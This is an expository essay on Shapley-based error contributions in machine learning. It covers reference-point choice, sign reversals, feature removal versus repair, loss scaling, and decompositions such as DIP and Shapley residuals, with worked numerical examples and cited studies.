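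In tasks where one answer is rare, cases with that answer usually start from a high loss because most background predictions give it a low probability. Their contributions can be strongly negative even when the model still gets them wrong. A single chart of all contributions mixes two starting levels, so it helps to plot the cases separately by true answer. For numerical outcomes, every true value can have its own starting level.

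The benchmark sometimes depends only slightly on the label. In a simulation in the XPER paper, the benchmark for an individual case is 0.5001 for one label and 0.4967 for the other, so a single benchmark of 0.5 would be accurate enough for most purposes.

### Evidence that the signs reverse

The worked examples prove that changing the reference can reverse signs, but not that it often does. Sarpong and Commey make a much stronger claim. They write that switching the baseline from zeros to means can change the sign that integrated gradients gives to most features of the same input, and they credit this to the article by Sturmfels and colleagues.

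The article does not support the claim. Sturmfels and colleagues explain the predictions of an image classifier, and their maps show only the absolute values of the pixels' contributions, without the signs. The baselines they compare are plain colours, blurred images, random noise, the image farthest from the original and images from the training data. The maps change visibly with the baseline, but the article does not count sign reversals. Even a count would be only indirect evidence about errors, because the article explains predictions. The claim could still be true for some models, because Sarpong and Commey only write that the signs *can* disagree.

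Bowen and Ungar's figures show, with real data, that changing the reference can reverse the sign of at least the sum of the contributions. With shuffled inputs as the reference, the contributions for 2008 and 2009 sum to +0.81. If we instead use a constant forecast equal to average growth in those two years, the reference has an R² of 0 by definition and the sum is −3.13. The model's forecasts were better than those from shuffled inputs but much worse than the constant.

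Changing the reference reverses the sign of the sum only when one reference has a higher loss than the model's prediction and the other has a lower loss. For a very accurate prediction, nearly every reasonable reference has a higher loss, so the sum stays negative. Reversals are more likely when the model did badly or when the true value is so typical that a simple guess would have done well. People often look at error contributions because a model did badly, so they should expect the choice of reference to matter. The signs of individual features' contributions are less stable than the sign of the sum, as in the example with references (6, 0) and (0, 6).

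### Is it a defect that the answer depends on the reference?

Lu (2025) argues in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* that common reference points distort explanations and that a better one exists. The main example is a short film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model correctly classified as negative. Lu tested orderings that language researchers had proposed and obtained a best ranking in which "confusing" supports the negative verdict most strongly and "plot" comes second. Shapley values with either marginal or conditional removal usually misplace "plot".

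The replacement words are the reason. In one step of the calculation, "practice" replaces "plot" and "brief" replaces "confusing", and the model gives a probability of 0.51 that the review is negative. When "plot" returns, the probability falls to 0.03. This makes "plot" seem to lower the probability sharply, but much of the drop comes from removing "practice", which had raised it. Lu considers only predictions, but the effect on the error would be just as misleading, because this step alone raises the log-loss from 0.66 to 3.36.

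Lu's solution is to prefer replacements that carry no information about the answer. The probability of each answer y should be the same whether or not we know the replacement x′, or p(y | x′) = p(y). Lu notes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, since words that are uninformative separately can still be informative together.

Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, treat dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers do not state their baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. Their example is a model that multiplies its two inputs, applied to the case (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the prediction rises from 0 to 1 and each feature gets 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other. With the baseline (1, 0), feature 1 is already at its actual value, so it gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1. The first result divides the change in prediction from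 (0, 0) to (1, 1) between the features, and the second divides the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Lu is concerned with what a word contributes compared with having no information from it. For that question, a replacement that carries its own information is a poor choice, even if it is disclosed. But other questions are also sensible. An engineer who wants to know why a forecast changed after a sensor was recalibrated, for example, should compare the new reading with the old one, which is highly informative.

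Sarpong and Commey's view is more convincing for error contributions, because a change in loss has no meaning without a starting loss. However, their condition is too weak, because a report should also justify the reference it states. A report could state that it used a blood sugar of 0 and still make a comparison that no doctor would find useful. Someone could also hide a harmful feature by choosing a reference equal to the feature's actual value, which guarantees a contribution of zero when the reference is a single fixed input.

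Tests of accuracy do not settle which baseline to use either. Sturmfels and colleagues ranked pixels under several baselines for 1,000 correctly classified images, then removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how quickly the model's score for the right answer fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform random noise generally did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Like the deletion test of Zhao and colleagues, this test tends to favour the baseline that resembles the values it puts in place of the removed pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues left open which baseline is best.

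### Choosing and stating a reference point

The choice should begin with the comparison that the reader cares about:

| Question about the error | Suitable reference point |
|---|---|
| Did the features improve on one forecast for everybody? | the average prediction |
| Did they improve on the prediction for a random other case? | a background dataset, with the losses averaged |
| What changed compared with a particular earlier or standard input? | that fixed input |
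| How do this case's inputs differ in effect from those of a certain group? | that group as the background |
| What raised a performance metric above its level for unrelated outcomes? | XPER's benchmark |

If the reference is a single input, it should be one that could occur. If it is a dataset, it should contain the cases the reader would expect, and enough of them that a different sample would give much the same reference loss. It also helps to compare the reference loss with the final loss, because when the two are close, a slightly different reference could reverse the sign of the sum.

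A simple check is to repeat the calculation with a second reasonable reference. If a feature lowers the error under both, that conclusion does not depend on the choice between them. If the sign reverses, both results can be reported, each with its reference, because the sign is not a fixed property of the feature.

A short statement of the reference point for the base example could read, "Compared with setting both inputs to 0, which gives a squared error of 25, feature 1 lowered the error by 12." With a background dataset, the statement should identify the data and give the number of cases, how absent values were drawn, and whether the predictions or the losses were averaged. Sarpong and Commey include the baseline and the number of reference samples in their reporting checklist, but when the quantity is a loss, the order of averaging should also be stated.

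## If a feature raised the error, should it be repaired or removed?

Deleting a feature with a positive error contribution is sometimes right, but the contribution does not measure what deletion would do. It averages over situations in which other features are missing too, whereas someone who deletes a feature keeps the others and usually retrains the model. The right choice also depends on why the feature raised the error. If a sensor sends wrong readings, fixing the sensor may work much better than deleting the feature.

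### Three effects of one feature

We can ask three separate questions about a feature's effect on the loss:

- How much does it change the loss on average, over all the orders in which the features can join? The error contribution answers this.
- How would the loss change if we withheld the feature from the existing model and kept the others?
- How would the loss change if we retrained the model without it?

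In the base example, the first two answers conflict. Feature 2 lowered the loss on average, with an error contribution of −9, but withholding it would cut the loss from 4 to 1. The contribution is negative because of the order in which feature 2 joins first. That order is irrelevant to a decision about feature 2 alone, because feature 1 would still be available.

We can't answer the third question from the four losses in the base example, because they all come from the same fixed model. A model retrained without the feature could give feature 1 a different weight to compensate. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) as the average loss of this retrained model minus that of the original.

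A feature can also have a negative error contribution even if the model could predict just as well without it. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with three features in a chain. X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the target is X3 plus noise. X1 and the noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The best possible prediction has a loss of 4 with no features, 3 with X1 alone, 2 with X2 alone and 1 whenever X3 is available. The error contributions of X1, X2 and X3 are −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6, respectively. Yet a model retrained on X3 alone would do as well as one with all three features, because X1 and X2 lower the loss only in orders where they are added before X3.

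Zheng and Raskutti suggest replacing the average over orders with the smallest improvement in any order. This minimum is 0 for X1 and X2 and 1 for X3, so it correctly picks out the one feature the model needs. The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to some group of features will still add nothing when the group grows. That assumption fails in an example that Ewald and colleagues use for another purpose, where the target is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips is heads. Neither flip helps alone, so the smallest improvement is 0 for both, but together they predict the target perfectly.

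In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) used small invented examples to argue that Shapley's axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. Sarpong and Commey cite the paper when warning that using a global Shapley score to choose features is a separate modelling decision.

### Subtracting a feature from the prediction

Samuele Mazzanti proposes a quicker test in *Your Features Are Important?*, a KDnuggets article. He subtracts a feature's prediction contribution from the model's prediction and recomputes the absolute error. He then subtracts this new error from the original error and averages the difference over all cases. A positive result means the feature made the predictions worse. Mazzanti calls the result the feature's "error contribution", but it is not a Shapley value of the error.

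For feature 2 of the base example, the full prediction of 7 has an absolute error of 2. Subtracting the feature's prediction contribution of 3 leaves 4, which has an error of 1, so Mazzanti's measure is +1. The Shapley value of the squared error is −9. A positive value means more error in both measures, but their signs differ here because Mazzanti's measure compares the full prediction only with the prediction that lacks feature 2.

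In a model that adds up its features' effects, the subtraction gives exactly the prediction that the fixed model would make without the feature, but this is no longer true when features interact. For example, suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, the case is (1, 1), the reference is (0, 0), and the true value is 0.6. The prediction is 1, the error is 0.4, and each feature has a prediction contribution of 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 leaves an error of 0.1, so Mazzanti's measure is +0.3 and the feature looks harmful. But setting the feature to 0 lowers the prediction to 0 and raises the error to 0.6, so the feature was helping.

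Mazzanti tested his measure on a tree-based model that used 120 past returns of financial assets to predict the return on gold 22 days ahead. He eliminated features in two ways, starting either with those that contributed least to the predictions or with those that were most harmful by his measure. The best model had a mean absolute error on the test data of 2.04 with the first method and 1.94 with the second, which is 5% lower.

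This is modest evidence that such a measure can identify good features to try deleting. It comes from one dataset and one random split. The split put neighbouring days, whose 22-day outcomes overlap heavily, into both the training and test data, so the test was easier than forecasting the future.

The more usual method, which removes the features with the smallest prediction contributions first, has some theoretical support. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that this is sound if the contributions are averaged over data with suitably scrambled columns, but notes that better elimination methods exist.

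### When no feature can raise the average error

Covert and colleagues prove that a global error contribution can never be positive when the model makes the best possible predictions, features are removed using conditional removal, and the error is measured with either squared error or cross-entropy (the average log-loss).

For squared error, the best possible model predicts the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. Averaging these predictions by conditional removal gives the best possible prediction from the features that remain, and its loss is

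$$L(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]$$

which is the variation in the target Y that is left once we know the features in S. An extra feature cannot increase this on average, because the best prediction could always ignore it. Every change in the formula for the Shapley value is therefore zero or negative, and so is their average. For cross-entropy, each change is minus the information that the feature adds about the target, which is never negative either.

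Under the same conditions, withholding a feature has the same effect as retraining without it, if the retrained model is also the best possible. Ewald and colleagues use this equivalence to interpret LOCO. The equivalence is only approximate for real models. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that, for squared error, as the fitted model approaches the best possible one, its SAGE values approach the Shapley values we would get from the best model for each subset of features.

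A feature that lowers the error on average can still have positive contributions in single cases. Suppose a barometer gives a warning on half of all days, and it rains on 80% of the days with a warning and 20% of the others. If we count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, the best predictions are 0.8 and 0.2. Without the barometer, the best prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. On four days in five the barometer is right, the loss is 0.04 and its contribution is −0.21. On the fifth day it is wrong, the loss is 0.64 and its contribution is +0.39. Its average contribution is −0.09. The barometer isn't broken on the days it is wrong, and removing it because of them would make the predictions worse overall.

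If a *global* contribution is positive under conditional removal, and sampling noise is not the reason, the model is not the best possible one for the data in question. It may have learned a chance pattern, or the data may have changed since training. For example, suppose the target equals X1, X2 is irrelevant, and both features are independent with variance 1. A poorly trained model predicts X1 + 0.5·X2. Its loss is 0.25, and X2's error contribution is +0.25. Removing X2 is the right response to the positive sign here, because withholding it or retraining without it brings the loss to 0.

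Conditional removal is of limited use for deciding which features to delete because it can credit a feature that the model ignores, like the number of rooms in the hypothetical town. Deleting that column would change none of the model's predictions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes this objection to SAGE.

The proof also requires a loss that uses the true outcomes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* studies a version that instead uses the squared distance from the model's own full prediction. The importance values in that version are never negative, however bad the model is, so they cannot reveal a harmful feature.

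### A useful feature with a positive contribution

Marginal removal gives no such guarantee. Even in a perfect model, a feature can have a positive global contribution, and deleting it can make the predictions much worse.

Let Z and U be independent, normally distributed quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is Z, but we can observe only two mixtures:

- X1 = Z + U
- X2 = U + 0.5Z

The model 2·X1 − 2·X2 predicts the target Z exactly, because the two U terms cancel. With marginal removal, a missing feature drops out of the formula, because both features average 0. With X1 alone, the model predicts 2Z + 2U and misses the target by Z + 2U, which gives an average loss of 1 + 4 = 5. With X2 alone, it predicts −2U − Z and misses by 2Z + 2U, which gives an average loss of 4 + 4 = 8.

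Conditional removal instead gives the best prediction from the remaining feature, which is 0.5·X1 when only X1 is available and 0.4·X2 when only X2 is available.

| Features available | Average loss, marginal removal | Average loss, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| X1 only | 5 | 0.5 |
| X2 only | 8 | 0.8 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

With marginal removal, X2 raises the loss by 7 if it joins first and lowers it by 5 if it joins second, so its error contribution is (7 − 5)/2 = +1. X1 raises the loss by 4 if it joins first and lowers it by 8 if it joins second, so its contribution is −2. With conditional removal, the contributions are −0.65 for X1 and −0.35 for X2.

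Deleting X2 because its Shapley value is +1 would make a perfect model worse. The loss would rise from 0 to 5 without retraining, or to 0.5 with retraining. X2 looks harmful because, when it is added before X1, the model subtracts noise that X1 has not yet added.

Ewald and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. They trained a linear model with interaction terms on five features. The first two, X1 and X2, were almost identical and unrelated to the target. The model explained 99.7% of the variation in the test data but contained the unnecessary expression 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, whose two parts almost cancel. With marginal removal, adding either feature alone made the predictions worse. The full SAGE values with marginal removal were inconclusive, and most features got values that signified harm. Ewald and colleagues say they cannot give clear guidance on what these values imply about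 the relationship between a feature and the target.

In their simulation, the first two features can both be removed, as long as they are removed together or the model is retrained, whereas the model for Z needs both of its features. In both cases, a feature makes the predictions worse when it is added before its partner.

### The rule for linear models

For the best linear model, a short rule gives these contributions without evaluating every subset of features. Here we assume that the features and the target have mean 0, that marginal removal replaces each absent feature with its mean, and that the loss is squared error.

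The local formula φᵢ = qᵢ(p₀ + p − 2y) applies to each case. The reference prediction p₀ is 0, and the prediction contribution qᵢ is the coefficient βᵢ times the feature's value. Averaging over all cases gives

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,p)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,Y)\bigr]$$

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the best linear model, the remaining errors Y − p have no covariance with any feature, because otherwise a change in that feature's coefficient would reduce the loss. The feature therefore has the same covariance with the prediction as with the target, and the formula becomes

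$$\phi_i=-\beta_i\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,Y)$$

A feature's contribution is positive when its coefficient and its covariance with the target have opposite signs. In the example with Z and U, X1 has a coefficient of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target, so its contribution is −2. X2 has a coefficient of −2 and a covariance of 0.5, so its contribution is +1. If we average the losses over the background cases instead of averaging the predictions first, both contributions double, to −4 and +2.

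This split is much older than SHAP. If we reverse the signs and divide by the variance of the target, we get a division of R² in which each feature's share is its standardized coefficient times its correlation with the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) cites a 1960 work by Hoffman for this division. In the example, the R² of 1 splits into 2 and −1.

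Other numbers can produce a negative share too. For a perfect model that adds two inputs, the rule gives each input its own variance plus its covariance with the other. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, point out that an input's share is negative when the two inputs are negatively correlated and the other input varies much more.

The simple rule holds only for data on which the coefficients are optimal. On new data, we need the longer formula, which also covers features that have gone wrong since training.

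### What repair can do that removal cannot

Suppose the target is the sum of two independent quantities with variance 1, and a perfect model adds the readings of two sensors. Then the second sensor is rewired so that its readings have the wrong sign. The loss rises from 0 to 4, and the second feature's error contribution is +3. The positive contribution correctly indicates that the model does better without these readings, since withholding them lowers the loss to 1. But correcting the sign of the readings lowers it further, back to 0.

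Retraining on the reversed readings would also bring the loss to 0, because the model would learn a coefficient of −1. But the loss would jump back to 4 once someone corrected the sensor. If the sensor sends random noise instead, retraining cannot recover the lost information. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that retraining may be unavoidable when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, but is ineffective against a defective sensor.

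The table below gives the average loss after each possible action for four features with positive contributions. It assumes that there is enough data for the retrained models to be the best possible and that the noisy sensor's readings have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Feature | Error contribution | Loss now | Withhold it | Retrain without it | Retrain with it | Repair the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
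| Irrelevant feature with a coefficient of 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing to repair |
| Sensor with the wrong sign | +3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor that sends noise | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 in the perfect model for Z, marginal removal | +1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | nothing to repair |

The noisy sensor and X2 both have a contribution of +1, but the sensor needs repair and X2 should stay as it is. To tell them apart, we have to look at the data and try the alternatives.

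### Where the sign found real faults

The hospital study by Lundberg and colleagues is the best-known demonstration that contributions to the loss can help people find a fault. It used 147,000 procedures from two large hospitals, with 2,185 features. After the team deliberately swapped the labels of two rooms, the contribution of the room 6 feature changed from negative to positive. The swap did not show in the overall error because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms.

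Lundberg and colleagues also found two problems they had not planted. In one, the general anaesthesia feature's contribution rose sharply for a short time soon after the simulated deployment began. They traced this to one hospital, where a broken link in the records system had left the anaesthesia-type field blank.

The other problem involved a feature that marks procedures to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The feature lowered the loss at first, but it gradually became less useful and was raising the loss by the end. The records were correct, but the hospital had adopted a faster type of catheter, improved another type and brought in specialized staff, so the procedures took less time than they had in the training data.

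These three faults need different remedies. The room labels need correcting, the link in the records system needs restoring, and the model needs retraining on recent procedures to learn the new durations. Deleting the features would have discarded information that was useful before the change.

This study calculated contributions using marginal removal, so a positive contribution would not have proved a fault, as X2 in the model for Z shows. The stronger evidence in the hospital was that the contributions *changed* and that staff could then find a reason in the records or in medical practice.

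Covert and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a 16-feature model that predicted whether customers would respond to a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. They made three faulty versions of the test data. One moved every month forward by one, and the other two changed the unit of call duration from minutes to seconds or to hours. Accuracy fell in all three. The SAGE value of the month was much lower than in clean validation data, and the changes of unit were also visible in the values for call duration. A fall in a SAGE value means the feature reduces the error less than before, and it can reveal a fault even if the value stays positive.

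Both studies show that a known fault can visibly change the affected feature's contribution. The hospital study also shows that examining such changes can reveal unknown faults. Neither study measured how often the method raises false alarms. Lundberg and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,185 features showed similar changes without a fault. If 1% did, staff would have had about 22 false leads to investigate.

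The statistical test for atrial fibrillation compared procedures early in the deployment with later ones and gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying this by 2,185, the number of features the researchers could have picked, still gives only about 10⁻¹⁵, so chance is a poor explanation for the drift. However, the test does not measure how many real changes in other features were harmless.

The hospital study also compared the method mainly with a single chart of the overall error. A chart of the average error in each operating room would probably have shown the swapped labels too. This kind of monitoring has to wait for the true outcomes. The length of an operation is known within hours, but the outcome of a loan or a patient's survival can take years to learn.

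### Faults that lower the error

A fault can also make a feature look more helpful. Chen and colleagues trained a model on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 to predict deaths, then tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. In the last two rounds of the test data, they changed the unit of body weight from kilograms to pounds, so the recorded weights more than doubled.

The fault was easy to see among people who died, because weight now raised the loss for many of them, but Chen and colleagues could not clearly identify it among survivors. The model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights raised its predicted chance of survival, which lowered the loss for people who did survive. Someone who looked only for positive contributions among the survivors would have missed a fault that affected every record in those two rounds.

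Chen and colleagues also tested hiding features from the fixed model. Hiding features with positive contributions to the loss clearly lowered the average loss, and hiding those with negative contributions raised it sharply. On average, the sign was a good guide to the effect of hiding features from this model. However, the contributions were calculated using the true outcomes of the same cases used in the test. The result does not show that hiding the same features would improve predictions for new cases, or that a model retrained without them would be better.

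### Testing a removal

If the records behind a positive contribution turn out to be correct, we can test whether removing the feature helps by retraining the model with and without it and comparing the losses on fresh data. This data should not include the sample used to compute the contributions, because a feature can look harmful in one sample by chance.

Covert and colleagues point out that if two useful features are perfectly correlated, a test that removes one feature at a time would make both look unimportant, because each can replace the other. Deleting both would then lose everything they contributed, so the remaining features need a new test after each deletion.

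## What does the size of a contribution measure?

The size of an error contribution is an amount of loss measured from the reference point, so it depends on both the loss function and the reference point.

### Units and the choice of loss

Squared error is measured in the square of the outcome's unit. If the base example predicts a price in euros, feature 1 lowered the loss by 12 squared euros. In cents, its contribution would be −120,000, because errors are 100 times larger and squared errors 10,000 times larger. The ratio between the features' contributions stays the same. Dividing the contributions by the variance of the outcomes, as R² does, removes the unit.

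A different loss can change the ratio too. With absolute error, the four losses in the base example are 5, 1, 2 and 2 instead of 25, 1, 4 and 4:

| Order of joining | Absolute error at each step | Change from feature 1 | Change from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 5, 1, 2 | −4 | +1 |
| 2, then 1 | 5, 2, 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | | −2 | −1 |

Feature 1 now has twice the contribution of feature 2. With squared error, −12 against −9, it had only a third more.

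The choice of loss can reverse the sign of a global contribution. Suppose a model has one feature and we look at six cases. In one case the feature cuts the error from 10 to 6, and in each of the other five it raises the error from 0 to 1. The squared error changes by −64 once and by +1 five times, an average of about −9.8. The absolute error changes by −4 once and by +1 five times, an average of about +0.17. Squared error gives the one large miss far more weight, which is reasonable only if large misses are that much worse. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) also describes choosing the rule that gives each subset its value as critical to the analysis.

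Some scales make a small contribution look large. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) divides measures of fit among the predictors, so positive values mean a better fit. One of the paper's models predicts the number of insurance claims among drivers who made at least one. The type of car contributes the most of the 13 predictors, 2.92 on the log-likelihood scale (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data). On a scale where 0 is a model without predictors and 1 is a perfect fit, it contributes 0.0103, and all 13 predictors together reach only 0.034.

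### Why the size is not a slope or the gain from a repair

A contribution describes a feature's whole move from the reference, averaged over the two orders. Dividing it by the distance the feature moved therefore doesn't show how the loss would change if the feature moved further. Feature 1 went from 0 to 4 and got −12, or −3 per unit, but raising it from 4 to 5 would move the prediction from 7 to 8 and raise the loss from 4 to 9.

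*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about predictions. It compares the models x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average 0. Both models predict 3, and each feature contributes 1 to the prediction in both. Yet raising x2 from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first model's prediction and 2 to the second's.

A positive contribution is not a part of the present error either. The perfect model for Z has no error, but X2 still gets +1 with marginal removal. The size also does not show how much error a repair would remove. The sensor with the wrong sign contributed +3, but repairing it reduced the loss by 4.

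### Percentage shares

Percentages are easy to read when all contributions have the same sign. In the base example, feature 1 accounts for 57% of the reduction of 21 and feature 2 for 43%. In the perfect model for Z, however, the contributions are −2 and +1, and dividing each by their sum of −1 gives 200% and −100%.

Here the negative percentage belongs to the feature that raised the loss. But with the reference (6, 0), the base example has contributions of −6 and +9 and a total of +3, so the shares are −200% and 300%. The negative percentage now belongs to the feature that *lowered* the loss. The percentages also become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of −10 and +9.9, which total −0.1, become 10,000% and −9,900%.

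Acemoglu and colleagues give two conditions for treating Shapley values as shares of a model's fit. The fit must be zero without predictors, and adding a predictor must never make it worse. If the best possible fit is also 1, each value is the share of a perfect fit that the predictor contributes. Their measure meets these conditions because they refit the model for every subset of predictors. Error contributions often break the second condition because they often come from a single fixed model, whose loss can rise when a predictor is added.

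Even when the first two conditions are met, the size of a contribution depends on the scale. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of doctor visits, the number of days of reduced activity contributes 0.125 on the scale that ends at 1, but 0.088 on McFadden's R², a common measure whose maximum for this model is only about 0.71. Both contributions are about 57% of their totals.

For error contributions, dividing by the reference loss is often safer. In the base example, the contributions become −48% and −36%, which leaves 16% of the starting loss. For the model for Z, they become −200% and +100%. Although one is larger than 100% in size, the signs keep their meaning and the contributions add up to the true change of −100%. This method fails only when the reference loss is zero or close to it. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would give −67% and +33% for the same model, which compares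 the two sizes but no longer adds up to the change in loss.

### Signed and absolute averages

Local contributions can be averaged with their signs or without them. Suppose three features have these contributions to the loss in four cases:

| Feature | Local contributions | Signed average | Average absolute value | Cases with the majority sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 100% |
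| B | −3, −3, −3, +5 | −1 | 3.5 | 75% |
| C | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 1 | 100% |

The signed average is a feature's global contribution, its net effect on the average loss. By this measure, A and B are equally helpful. The average absolute value measures how much a feature moves the loss in either direction. By that measure, B ranks first and A and C tie, although A always lowered the error and C always raised it.

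The habit of dropping the sign comes from explaining predictions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes the convention of sorting features in charts by the absolute size of their contributions. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) takes absolute values and rescales them across features to compare them with another importance score that is always positive. This makes sense for predictions, because a large contribution in either direction shows that the model relies on the feature. When the contributions are to a loss, dropping the sign hides whether the feature reduced the error. *LLpowershap* (2024), a feature selection method, therefore keeps the signs of its contributions to the log-loss and reverses them, so that a positive value means less error.

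*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* compares the two kinds of ranking in a credit-scoring study. The amount of funding accounts for about 40% of the gain in AUC under XPER but only 28% of the total absolute SHAP values, while the car price's share is more than twice as large in SHAP as in XPER. But the two methods also divide different quantities, since SHAP divides predictions and XPER divides performance, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from dropping the signs.

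In the same study, job tenure has contributions of opposite signs. Long tenure improves the model's performance for borrowers who repaid and worsens it for those who defaulted, because the model treats long tenure as a sign of low risk. Averaging the signed contributions lets these effects offset each other, while averaging their absolute values adds them together.

A signed average can be zero even when every local contribution is large, so it helps to give a second figure with it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports signed averages of prediction contributions over 2,000 examples, together with the share of examples that have the majority sign. That share, the last column in the table above, works equally well for contributions to error.

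### What one number mixes together

A contribution combines several effects, even in a single case or when its sign is the same in every case. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) explains that a feature's contribution depends on the other features in the model because correlated features carry overlapping information and features can interact.

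König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, separate these effects with a method called DIP. It assumes squared error and the best possible predictions. The predictive power v(S) of a group of features is the loss that it removes, so positive means less error. When feature j joins the group S, the extra predictive power is

$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=v(j)+\operatorname{Var}(h)-\operatorname{Dep}(j,S)$$

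The first term is what the feature achieves alone. To get the other two, take the best prediction of the form g_j + g_S, where g_j uses only feature j and g_S uses only the features in S. The remainder h is the difference between the best prediction of any form and this sum. Its variance measures the interaction, and it can never be negative. The dependence term is

$$\operatorname{Dep}(j,S)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g_j\mid X_S]\bigr)+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g_S\mid X_j]\bigr)+2\operatorname{Cov}(g_j,g_S)$$

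The two variances measure how well the other side predicts each part of the sum, and so how redundant that part is. The covariance can be positive or negative. Averaging all three effects with the Shapley weights splits a SAGE value into standalone, interaction and dependence parts.

One of König and colleagues' examples, shifted here by a constant, is an exam in which students get 8 points if they did their homework, studied for at least ten hours, or both. Everyone else gets 0. Students who do one usually do the other:

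| Homework | Studied | Share of students | Points | Best sum | Remainder h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| yes | no | 1/8 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| no | yes | 1/8 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| yes | yes | 3/8 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The average loss is 15 with no features, 6 with either one and 0 with both. Adding a feature first reduces the loss by 9 and adding it second reduces the loss by 6, so each feature's SAGE value is 7.5 and its error contribution is −7.5. The reduction of 6 from adding a feature second equals the standalone reduction of 9, plus 3 for the interaction, minus 6 for the dependence (2 from the two variances and 4 from the covariance). Each feature is added second in half the orders, so its SAGE value includes half of the interaction and dependence terms, giving 9 + 1.5 − 3 = 7.5.

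Dependence can also make a feature more useful. In another of their examples, homework is worth 4 points and a review session 2, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone does not help predict the points, because students who attend and students who skip both average 3. Once we know whether a student did the homework, attendance removes the remaining loss of 0.75. Its SAGE value of 0.375 comes entirely from dependence.

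The losses for all the subsets don't determine this split. If Y = X1 + X2 and the features are independent with equal variance, each feature alone removes half the loss and together they remove all of it. The same is true if Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 and the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each feature's Shapley share is therefore one half in both cases. But the first case has no interaction or dependence, while in the second the interaction and dependence effects cancel, each amounting to 0.26 of the variance of Y. DIP distinguishes the cases because it also fits the best additive model.

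König and colleagues applied DIP to 6,496 wines with quality scores. Residual sugar had a high SAGE value but predicted little by itself, and its correlation with quality was −0.03. Sugar makes wine denser, and denser wines tended to score lower. Among wines of similar density, sugar had an average correlation of +0.17 with quality. Citric acid was one of the better predictors alone, but its SAGE value was small because other features, such as volatile acidity, carried much of the same information. In Californian housing data, longitude and latitude owed much of their importance to interactions, since both are needed to specify a location.

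These results are estimates from fitted models and 100 random orders. DIP also leaves out marginal removal and badly fitted models, the situations where a global error contribution can be positive, so it can explain why a feature helps more or less but not why one appears to do harm.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) argues that how to treat shared information depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. Suppose Y equals X1, X2 has a correlation of 0.6 with X1, and all variances equal 1. Retraining without X1 raises the loss by 0.64, while retraining without X2 leaves it unchanged. A classical division of R², which the paper extends to nonlinear models, instead gives 0.82 to X1 and 0.18 to X2, as do the SAGE values here. The retraining results suit someone deciding which measurements to buy, while the R² division suits someone who wants to know which measurements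 carry the signal.

### Shapley residuals

A contribution describes a feature well if the feature changes the loss by the same amount whichever other features are present. Arthur, an AI company, illustrates this on its blog with a pub quiz team. One player always adds 9 points and has a Shapley value of 9. A second player adds 1 point, but the team loses that point if a third player is there to argue with him. The second and third players have values of 0.5 and −0.5, although neither ever changes the score by half a point.

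Shapley residuals, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, measure this variation. For feature i, they list every change that can occur when a feature joins a group, keep the changes that i makes and set all the others to zero. They then find the game vᵢ whose own changes come closest to this list by least squares. The residual rᵢ is what is left over:

$$\nabla_i v=\nabla v_i+r_i$$

Here ∇ᵢv is the list and ∇vᵢ contains the changes in the closest game. Feature i's Shapley value is the total change in that game from no features to all of them. The residual is zero exactly when the feature makes the same change to every group.

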